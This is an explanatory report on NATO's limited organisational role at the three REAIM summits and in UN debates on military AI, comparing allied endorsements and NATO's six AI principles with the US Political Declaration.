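# NATO at the REAIM summits and in international debates on military AI

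## NATO, its consensus rule and the forums on military AI

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Twelve states founded it in 1949 by signing the North Atlantic Treaty, under which each member, or ally, treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military artificial intelligence in October 2021. Since 2023 a wider group of governments has debated rules for military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), through a US-drafted Political Declaration, and at the United Nations, where talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In these outside forums the allies mostly speak, endorse and vote individually. How the alliance reaches decisions and which forums have a place for an organisation like NATO help explain why.

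### How the allies decide

The allies make joint decisions in the North Atlantic Council, which the NATO Secretary General chairs and where every ally has a seat. The Council decides by consensus, without a vote, so any ally, however small, can block a decision. According to NATO (2023), the same principle applies in every committee below the Council, and a "NATO decision" is the collective will of all its member states. The document also acknowledges that members sometimes "agree to disagree".

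NATO's consensus rule is a custom. The North Atlantic Treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member but sets out no general voting procedure, as the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) explains in a memo. In *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?*, a report for the NATO Defense College, Traugutt (2016) found no official NATO document that states the rule directly, although NATO's public website now does.

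In practice, NATO allies often reach consensus by staying silent. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a draft and sets a deadline. The draft stands unless an ally objects in time, in which case it fails or goes back to negotiation. An ally that dislikes a text can therefore let it through without explicitly approving it. According to *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, an ally can also raise its concern anonymously.

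One objection did become public, in February 2003, shortly before the Iraq war. The United States asked NATO to start planning to help defend Turkey in case Iraq attacked. France, Germany and Belgium argued that agreeing would mean accepting that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspections, which they thought unproven, and would serve as a pretext for war. The Secretary General, George Robertson, invoked the silence procedure, under which any government that objected had to tell him in a formal letter. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, records that the three governments did so before the deadline. According to FOI, some US senators then proposed abolishing the consensus rule, without success.

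NATO may have no position on a subject for at least two reasons, which look the same from outside. The allies may have tried to agree and failed, or nobody may have put a draft in front of them.

### Four things that people call "NATO"

News reports and conference programmes use the name "NATO" loosely. Sometimes they mean the 32 allied governments, which have their own foreign ministries and instruct their own diplomats, so a Dutch minister who speaks at a summit speaks for the Netherlands. They can also mean the Council, the only one of the four that can commit all the allies at once to a political position.

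"NATO" also refers to the international staff at the Brussels headquarters, whom the Secretary General leads, and the military commands. They prepare the allies' decisions and carry them out. A NATO official on a panel can present policy the allies have already agreed, but has no authority to make new policy.

The centres of excellence are the easiest to misunderstand. They are specialist institutes, each with a field such as cyber defence or military medicine. One country or a group of countries pays for each centre, and C2COE, the centre for command and control, lists "no cost to NATO" as one of the principles behind such institutes. NATO accredits the centres, but they are outside its formal command structure (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Centres of Excellence*, 2026). A centre can therefore send a speaker to a conference with NATO's name on their badge even though the Council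 has not approved what they will say.

### Military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, including software that sorts satellite images, predicts when an engine will fail, plans supply convoys or recommends targets to an officer. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC), covers what governments have said about the law on detention, maritime systems and humanitarian services as well as combat in this area.

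Lethal autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject. The term usually means weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, but governments dispute the definition. In the UN expert talks in 2018, some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others did not want the lack of one to hold up progress. The experts also observed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) that autonomy is a spectrum and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. Governments still had not agreed on a definition six years later, when the Secretary-General summarised their competing proposals in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

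A program that proposes targets for an officer to approve is military AI, and it can affect who gets killed, but under the usual definition it is not an autonomous weapon. A weapon can also be autonomous without machine learning, if it picks its own targets using a simple sensor and fixed rules.

The forums divide roughly between those on autonomous weapons and those on military AI more broadly, because their mandates differ. The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, so maintenance software has no obvious place there. The forums also deal with different kinds of rules. Governments can ban a type of weapon or limit its use by treaty, and many want to. The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration cover AI across a whole army, from payroll to targeting, and work with principles and good practice instead. Governments that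 do not want a new treaty probably find them more comfortable.

The line is not absolute. During the 2026 expert talks, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Canada's defence ministry held a side event on how armies buy AI, and other organisers held one on "military AI beyond weapons", according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### Who takes part, and by what rule

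The REAIM summits met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Companies, researchers and international organisations attend alongside governments, but only governments endorse the closing documents, and each decides for itself. An endorsement is a public statement of support for a non-binding text. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, works in the same way but is not tied to a summit. No government has a veto in either process, and one that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it.

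The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose 128 parties also decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press pointed out in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States discuss lethal autonomous weapons in detail in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. Delegations were already divided on this by 2022, when the options they had put forward included legally binding instruments, a non-binding one, and no further legal measures, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The Group's reports create no legal obligations. To create them, the parties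 would have to adopt a protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and covers both subjects in separate resolutions. All 193 UN members sit on it with one vote each, and a majority is enough to adopt a draft resolution. The full Assembly then votes on the draft, and the resolutions it passes are recommendations.

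| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | Who endorses or decides | Decision rule | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Military AI | Governments, companies, researchers, organisations | Governments | Each chooses whether to endorse | No |
| Political Declaration | Military AI and autonomy | States | States | Each chooses whether to endorse | No |
| CCW and its Group of Governmental Experts | Lethal autonomous weapons | Parties and signatories; others as observers | Parties | Consensus | Reports no; a protocol would bind states that join it |
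| First Committee | Both, among other disarmament topics | All UN members; observers | UN members | Majority vote | No |

In the Council and the CCW, which decide by consensus, an ally that dislikes a text can block it or let it pass in silence. In the First Committee, no ally can block a text alone, and once there is a vote, each has to vote yes or no, abstain, or stay away. The UN publishes the result country by country, which makes it easier to find out what individual allies think.

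### NATO's standing at the United Nations

Only states vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly also gives organisations standing invitations to attend as observers. In February 2025 there were 119 holders of these invitations, including the African Union, the European Union (EU) and the International Olympic Committee. NATO does not appear in the United Nations' *List of non-member States, entities and organizations having received a standing invitation* (2025). The Assembly does not bar military alliances, since the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization has had an invitation since 2004. The list does not show whether NATO ever sought one.

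The EU has held observer status since 1974, and a second resolution in 2011 enlarged its role. Its representatives may now speak among those of the major groups of states and present proposals that EU members have agreed, but they still cannot vote.

The CCW is more open. Non-party states and "relevant international and non-governmental organizations" may attend as observers, according to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents*, a guide to the treaty's meetings. An organisation does not need UN observer status first. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, list intergovernmental organisations as a category of CCW observer separate from those with UN observer status. In principle, then, NATO could ask to attend as an observer.

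There is little sign that NATO has taken part as an organisation. The EU and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attended the expert talks in 2018, along with the African Union and two UN bodies. Both attended again in 2022, with the UN's disarmament research institute. For 2019, the United Nations (2019) listed only the EU and the ICRC under international organisations. The EU, the ICRC and a Geneva demining centre attended the annual meeting of the treaty's parties in November 2025. NATO is on none of these four lists. They are not a complete series, so NATO may have attended in another year, and they would not show a NATO official sitting with a national delegation.

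At the 2025 meeting, most European allies spoke collectively through the EU, not NATO. All 32 allies except Romania attended, but none of the 19 working papers in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the meeting came from NATO. The first came from the EU and was joined by eight countries outside it, five of which are allies: Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Norway. In that paper, the European Union (2025) and its partners welcomed the Group's work on autonomous weapons.

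Another of the papers came close to being an allied position. The role of observers has been in dispute since 2023, when Russia objected to their speaking in the formal sessions. In 2025 Australia submitted a defence of observers, including intergovernmental organisations, on behalf of a long list of CCW High Contracting Parties (2025), the treaty's term for its member states. The list includes 30 of the 32 allies, all but the United States and Türkiye. That would be a large majority in a First Committee vote, but it is not enough for a NATO statement, which requires consensus.

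Consensus alone does not seem to explain the whole difference between NATO and the EU. EU governments, as a rule, also need unanimity for a common position in foreign policy, yet they produce papers for Geneva. Unlike NATO, the EU has a recognised place in these meetings and regularly uses it.

### What the records can show

A conference programme can show that a NATO official or a centre of excellence had a slot, and perhaps the topic, but not who cleared the speech. An endorsement shows that a government supported a text on a given date. A missing endorsement is harder to interpret, since the government may have opposed the text, still been consulting its ministries, or not sent anyone. A vote shows a government's choice on one text, though it may dislike much of what it votes for. Adoption by consensus reveals less than a vote, because it shows only that no state with a veto used it.

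None of these records shows private consultations. If 25 allies vote the same way in New York, they may have coordinated in Brussels the week before, followed an EU line, or reached the same view separately. The public record of the vote would be the same in each case.

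## What programmes and endorsement lists show about the REAIM summits

There is little record of NATO as an organisation at the three REAIM summits, but its member governments have been among the main supporters. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 29 of today's 32 allies as endorsing the Hague document. The corresponding list for A Coruña, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), included 24 by July 2026. The United States is on the first list but not the second.

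### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, and the United States launched its Political Declaration there. The summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit produced the Call to Action, a non-binding text on military AI in general that does not contain the word "weapon".

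As far as the British delegation knew, NATO did not host a session at the 2023 REAIM summit. The evidence is one line in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), the minutes of a 19 April meeting at which officials told outside advisers about the summit. Someone said there had been "no specific NATO event", and that NATO had separately published its AI strategy and principles and set up its Data and AI Review Board. The British ran their own workshop, which filled a room with 60 people.

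However, Colonel Mietta Groeneveld, a Dutch army officer and director of the NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence, joined a panel on the future battlefield and the safe adoption of AI, according to NATO C2COE (2023). The two records are compatible, because speaking on a panel is different from hosting an event, and the director of a centre of excellence cannot commit the allies to anything. The British remark is also fairly weak evidence. It comes from a discussion two months later, and the summit had around 35 breakout sessions, so a NATO official could have spoken at one without the British noticing.

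The Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, mentioned NATO when describing her country's plans. In a statement from the Government of the Netherlands, she promised to keep working on responsible AI with partners "within existing alliances, such as the EU and NATO".

The Call to Action has 25 points, most of them about learning and exchange. Governments that support the REAIM (2023) text commit to ensuring that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use military AI. They acknowledge that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it before enough research and testing. They invite states to write national strategies and principles, train people and share lessons, and they encourage companies to share good practice where national security and trade secrets allow. The text sets no limit on any particular system.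 Most of the allies had already agreed principles through NATO in 2021, so endorsing it probably required little more of them.

The official list of supporters has 57 names. Dutch News reported 60, which is almost certainly a rounding, since Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), an analysis from a month later, also gives 57. Another 20 or so governments attended without signing, for reasons that were unclear when Courthouse News reported on the closing day.

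Albania, Hungary and Iceland are the only current NATO allies missing from the Dutch list. Of NATO's 30 members at the time, 27 endorsed, as did Finland and Sweden, which joined later.

China is also on the list. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report on the third summit, does not count China among the supporters of either earlier document, which is wrong for 2023. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, an earlier Reuters report by Lee, correctly includes China among the 2023 supporters.

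### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). Ninety-six governments sent representatives, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024).

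The closing document, the Blueprint for Action, is more specific than the Call to Action. In REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint's supporters name the uses that may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and cyber, electronic and information operations. They affirm that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, whereas the Call to Action referred only to international law in general. They also state that humans must keep an appropriate degree of involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force, and can never transfer responsibility to a machine.

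One paragraph stresses that humans must keep control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Another reassures governments that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development.

The number of allies that endorsed the Seoul document is unknown. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives a total of 61 states without listing them. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), citing the ministry, names nine, including the allies France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The number of allies is probably far higher than four, since 29 of today's allies had endorsed the previous document and two allies were co-hosts. China sent a delegation but chose not to endorse the document.

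There is no confirmed NATO speaker at the Seoul summit. The Korea Times (2024) names the chief of South Korea's air force and a senior official from Singapore's defence ministry among the plenary speakers, and Dawn names Radha Plumb, the US defence department's chief AI officer. The South Korean ministry's summary does not name the speakers at the summit's 47 breakout sessions, so a NATO official's appearance on one of those panels could easily have gone unreported.

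### The link with NATO's Indo-Pacific partners

South Korea's president had linked the summit to NATO two months earlier. At the NATO summit in Washington in July 2024, the alliance and its four Indo-Pacific partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) decided to pursue joint "Flagship Projects" on cyber defence, disinformation and advanced technologies. In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2024) told the leaders there that South Korea and the Netherlands would host REAIM to lead the way on international norms for AI, and described this as "one of the Flagship Projects".

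The unofficial English translation does not make clear whether the project was the summit itself or only the work on AI norms. Either way, REAIM did not start as a NATO project. South Korea announced its plan to host a second summit while in The Hague in February 2023, more than a year before the Washington decision. Two of the co-hosts, Kenya and Singapore, are neither allies nor among the four partners. The Blueprint's list of related initiatives includes the Political Declaration and the UN's disarmament bodies, but not NATO. Yoon was probably offering NATO's leaders a connection to a summit South Korea already planned to hold.

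Admiral Rob Bauer, chair of NATO's Military Committee, in which the allies' chiefs of defence meet, was in Seoul the day after the REAIM summit there ended. He took part in the Seoul Defense Dialogue, a separate conference, on 11 and 12 September (NATO, 2024). In the speech that NATO published, Bauer talked about Ukraine, North Korea, China and the value of partnerships. His examples of joint work with the four Indo-Pacific partners were arms control, cyber defence, climate change and maritime security, and he mentioned neither AI nor REAIM. The session was about deterring war, so the omission does not mean much. Still, if NATO had seen the summit as a showpiece of its partnership with South Korea, this speech was an obvious place to mention it.

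Three of the four partners have supported the summits fairly steadily. Australia, Japan and South Korea are on both the Dutch and the Spanish lists, and New Zealand is on neither.

### The global commission

At the first summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a group of experts in computer science, engineering, law, defence and ethics. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, runs its secretariat.

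After meetings in Washington, Seoul, Stellenbosch and Abu Dhabi, the commissioners held their last meeting at HCSS's offices in The Hague on 24 and 25 June 2025, "in the margins of the 2025 NATO Summit" (HCSS, 2025). The think tank considered NATO to have "a leading role" in promoting responsible military AI, but reported no NATO decision on the commission's work. The timing made it easier to meet NATO officials and allied delegations, but did not make the commission's views NATO policy.

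Those views appeared three months later in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), which made five core recommendations. These included a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a permanent forum for dialogue. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, the governments that met in A Coruña took up only two of the five recommendations, which did not include the binding agreement or the permanent forum.

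### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of some months. Delegations from 85 countries attended. By then the Netherlands and South Korea had also sponsored resolutions on military AI at the UN General Assembly.

The closing document, Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. In the REAIM text, governments invite one another to:

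- review the legality of AI-enabled weapons and consider assessing the risks of a system before they use it;
- test systems for defined uses, train the people who operate them, and keep audit trails;
- appoint a national contact, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer";
- share information about national policies, and consider visits to each other's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

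Decision-support software should not replace human judgement. Governments should also anticipate advances that outpace their methods of checking AI, up to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Much of the wording is soft, with verbs such as "consider" and "encourage", and with exceptions for national security.

Pathways to Action does not mention the US Political Declaration, which the Blueprint had listed among related initiatives. It also drops the Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this second omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their weapons. That may explain why governments did not take up the commission's idea of a binding agreement, but not why they dropped a non-binding paragraph that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed 17 months earlier.

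Only 35 governments signed on the day, Waldersee reported. They included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and the Spanish ministry's list had reached 45 by July. The ministry labels the list "As of today" without giving a date, so other governments may have joined since. The eight NATO allies not on the list in July were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.

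The United States does not seem to have given a public reason. Several delegates and attendees told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Either explanation could apply to the United States, but both remarks were about "some" countries in general.

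The word NATO does not appear in the programme that REAIM (2026) issued three days before the summit. In one session, the organisers reserved places for speakers, not yet named, from France, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, but none for an international organisation. The programme gives speakers' names and sometimes their military ranks, but hardly ever their employers, so one of the officers or researchers listed could work for NATO's staff or a centre of excellence. Other sources identify a few of the speakers, including Afina and Mei Ching Liu. Liu, who moderated a session on confidence-building, works at RSIS and co-wrote its commentary on the summit.

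HCSS also held a closed roundtable for the commission in A Coruña, on cooperation between defence institutions, scientific centres and policymakers. HCSS (2026) thanked seven states for their contributions, including five NATO allies: Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. HCSS (2026) did not mention NATO itself.

### Allied support across the three documents

The table counts today's 32 allies throughout, including Finland and Sweden, which were not yet members in February 2023.

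| Document | Supporters | Allies among them | Allies missing | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | 57 | 29 | Albania, Hungary, Iceland | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | 61 | At least 4 | Unknown, no country list | Endorsed |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 35 on the day, 45 by July | 24 by July | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia, United States | Did not endorse |

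Between the first document and the third, support fell from 29 to 24 among allies and from 28 to 21 among everyone else. Allies make up slightly more than half of both lists. These figures understate the decline, because the A Coruña list had five months to grow, while the Dutch government had all 57 names when its summit closed. Counted on each summit's closing day, total support fell from 57 to 35.

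Eight allies endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not Pathways to Action in 2026, and three did the reverse, which makes a net loss of five. The other 21 allies endorsed both, so every ally has endorsed at least one of the two texts.

### What a missing name can mean

A single absence may mean little. Three years later, the absence of Albania, Hungary and Iceland in 2023 could no longer be read as opposition to the whole process. Some of the ten governments that joined Pathways to Action a few weeks or months after the summit may also have needed longer to get approval at home.

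Without an attendance list or a statement from the seven European allies missing in 2026, it is unclear whether they refused to endorse or only delayed. Four of them, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, border Russia and may not want to restrict their own forces while Russia develops military AI quickly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a similar dilemma to Waldersee, though he was speaking about governments in general. A border with Russia does not account for the whole pattern, since Finland and Norway also have one and endorsed, while Montenegro and North Macedonia are missing without one.

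The absence of the United States from the 2026 list is better evidence of a choice, because it had endorsed both earlier documents and Reuters reported that it "opted out" of this one. But its absence does not show which part of the text, if any, it disliked, or whether it objected to signing a joint declaration at all. Staying off the 2026 list also does not withdraw its earlier endorsements.

NATO is on neither published list, although it could have offered its support. The governments behind all three documents invited international organisations to join in, and in the Blueprint they welcomed those that wished to "support and associate with" it. The Dutch and Spanish lists contain no organisations, so the EU and the African Union are also missing. The Council could have associated NATO with a REAIM document only if no ally objected, including allies that had not endorsed the text. There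 is no public sign that any ally proposed doing so.

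## NATO's principles and the US Political Declaration compared

NATO's text on military AI, the six Principles of Responsible Use, largely overlaps with the US Political Declaration, and a few phrases are identical. Thirty of today's 32 allies had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023, but there is no public sign that NATO itself did.

### The six Principles of Responsible Use

In the published summary of its 2021 AI strategy, NATO sets out six principles:

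- **Lawfulness:** AI applications comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable".
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people develop and use AI with appropriate judgement and care, and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or the allies have ways to verify them.
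- **Reliability:** each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing within those uses continues throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended consequences and step in when it behaves in an unintended way.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

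The principles commit "Allies and NATO", meaning both national armed forces and NATO's own staff and commands. They apply to every type of AI application. The commitment is political. It does not change existing legal obligations, and the strategy sets no penalty for an ally that ignores it. NATO calls the principles a "baseline" and notes that some allies already had their own.

The allies revised the strategy in 2024 but did not change its six principles. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from NATO headquarters, gives the aim of the revision as speeding up responsible adoption. In the revised strategy, NATO considers it "vital" to start using generative AI and similar technologies as soon as possible. It also plans a network for testing AI across the alliance and wants a larger part in shaping international norms.

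### Two versions of the Political Declaration

The version of the Political Declaration that the US State Department launched in The Hague on 16 February 2023 had twelve points, which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Depp (2024) points out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that no other government publicly signed that version.

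After negotiations with other governments, the United States published a new version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in November 2023. It has ten measures, lettered A to J. Endorsing states pledge to carry them out, release "appropriate information" on how they do so, keep talking to one another and promote the measures elsewhere.

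Some changes loosened the text. The February version called for "effective steps" to keep military AI lawful, which became "appropriate steps" in November. The November version also removed the reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on taking care, and it cut a sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

The revision also added that personnel should have training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that states should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, singles out the addition on civilians. The revision moved the commitment to keep discussing and promoting the measures from the numbered points to the pledges at the end, although Depp writes that it abandoned the commitment.

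The largest cut was the passage on nuclear weapons. In February the United States had asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using them. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many of the governments without such weapons were reluctant to limit them because they thought limits would make the weapons seem legitimate. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the same reason but cites Depp for it, so there is only one account. The passage returned in almost the same words in the Seoul Blueprint ten months later. NATO's six principles have never included a similar passage.

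### The texts side by side

| NATO principle | Closest measures in the Declaration | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | B: legal reviews and other appropriate steps | NATO includes human rights law by name. The Declaration names only humanitarian law, but adds the protection of civilians. |
| Responsibility and accountability | C: oversight by senior officials; E: appropriate care | The Declaration makes senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. NATO does not say who is responsible. |
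| Explainability and traceability | F: transparent and auditable development; G: training | The Declaration requires transparency only towards a state's own defence personnel. NATO does not mention training. |
| Reliability | H: well-defined uses; I: testing over the whole life cycle | Very similar. The Declaration adds monitoring of systems that keep learning, and NATO adds certification. |
| Governability | J: safeguards against failures | NATO requires appropriate human-machine interaction. The Declaration does not. |
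| Bias mitigation | D: proactive steps against unintended bias | Almost identical. NATO also mentions data sets. |

Measure A has no counterpart among the six principles. It asks states to make sure their armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's measures.

Suppose an allied navy uses an uncrewed boat to patrol a harbour, and the boat starts following fishing vessels that it should ignore. Under NATO's governability principle, the navy must already have a way to notice the problem and a way to act on it. The principle gives switching the system off only as an example, so calling the boat back to port would also be enough. An operator must also be able to interact with the boat to an "appropriate" degree.

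Under measure J, the navy should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures. The abilities to notice the problem and respond to it are only examples, so the navy could argue that confining the boat to a small area was enough. The February version was stricter than either text, because it called for systems that people could disengage or deactivate.

Neither NATO's principle nor measure J specifies how quickly anyone must act, or requires the navy to investigate or tell its allies. Steene and Jenks's 2023 paper, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, says that the worse the possible consequences of a failure, the stricter the safeguards should be. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration. The paper also accepts safeguards that work without a human, such as software that destroys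 a failing space rocket faster than a person could.

### Where the similar wording comes from

The US Defense Department issued ethical principles for AI in 2020, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023), and both texts draw on them. NATO adopted its own principles a year later and describes them as based on "Allied approaches", which included the American one.

In a statement quoted by Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a senior Pentagon official said the Declaration "builds on" the department's work on ethical AI and autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's measure on bias to the Pentagon principle called "Equitable", and describe NATO's version as "very similar".

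NATO's principles predate the Declaration by 16 months, and the Declaration's November revision probably borrowed from them. The Pentagon's principle and the February version both refer to "deliberate steps" against bias, whereas NATO's principle and the November version refer to "proactive steps". The clause about switching systems off also moved closer to NATO's wording. In February it concerned systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior", but in November this became "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior", which is NATO's phrase apart from the American spelling.

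Depp reads the word "proactive" as a sign that governments wanted to deal with bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that allied negotiators suggested wording their governments had already accepted in NATO. There seems to be no public drafting record to confirm this, but two matches with NATO's wording in ten short measures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Which allies endorsed it

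Only states can endorse the Declaration. The Council could still have welcomed it, but there is no public sign that it did. In its revised AI strategy, published eight months after the final text, NATO refers to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI but not to the Declaration. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a separate body of legislators from allied countries, addressed AI in Resolution 495 (2024), but it cannot commit NATO or the allied governments.

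The United States had its own reasons not to present the Declaration as a NATO project. At the launch, a State Department official quoted by Kahn wanted "international buy-in, not just a NATO buy-in", including from Asia and Latin America.

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a statement from 13 November 2023, seems to contain the latest official list that names every endorser. It names 46 endorsers including the United States, and 30 of them are current NATO allies. Norway and Poland are the only allies missing. The list includes Albania, Hungary and Iceland, the three allies that had not endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague.

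The total had risen to 58 by the end of 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) lists Ukraine, Israel and New Zealand among the recent additions. Norway or Poland may also have joined. Norway had not done so by late March 2024, when Depp urged the United States to make it a priority. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, counts "all EU states" among the signatories, which would include Poland. But the report gives no date or list, and Poland was the only EU member missing in 2023, so this could easily be a mistake.

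Neither Poland's nor Norway's absence appears to reflect opposition to the Declaration's content. In May 2023 Poland joined the United States and five other governments in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Norway's national principles, set out in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025), are close to NATO's but go further on one point by requiring "meaningful human control". Norway may have found the Declaration too weak, but its submission does not mention the Declaration.

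### The Declaration since 2025

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The states planned three working groups, on testing and assurance, on accountability and on oversight. The chairs were to include three NATO members (the United States, Canada and Portugal) as well as Austria and Bahrain.

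There is no public record of another plenary since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, or of a formal US withdrawal from the Political Declaration. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee that October, the United States said it continued to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The statement rejected global governance of AI and did not mention the Declaration, although this was an obvious place to promote it.

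In February 2026, after the United States did not endorse the A Coruña summit document, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM process could absorb some of the training and support "previously done" under the Declaration. That wording suggests the work had stopped or at least slowed. The Declaration is probably best described as dormant. Its text still stands and its endorsers have not had to retract anything, but the country that ran the process seems to have lost interest.

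### NATO's review board and the missing standard

In October 2022, NATO set up a permanent body, the Data and AI Review Board, to turn its own principles into practical tools without creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly (NATO, 2022). The Board has one nominee from each ally. Its members can be lawyers, engineers or philosophers, and they need not work for a government.

The most important of these tools was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. The Board began work on it on 7 February 2023, eight days before the summit in The Hague, and NATO expected to finish it by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). It was to be a process standard, used to check how people develop and manage a system rather than to set a score for the system to reach. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it, but for allies it would be voluntary, like the Board's other tools.

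No public evidence shows that NATO ever issued the standard. Nguyen's slides from May 2024 list NATO's main policies on new technology up to that year and do not include it, though the list may have left out technical documents. Two months later, NATO's revised strategy still described best practices for certifying AI as something to develop. Unless NATO had finished the standard and kept it internal, it had missed the deadline by then.

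NATO may instead have used a version of the Pentagon's toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who develop or buy AI. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team had worked with NATO on such a version. The team adapted it to NATO's six principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, but it is not public. This work shows that American practice was still influencing NATO's three years after NATO adopted its principles.

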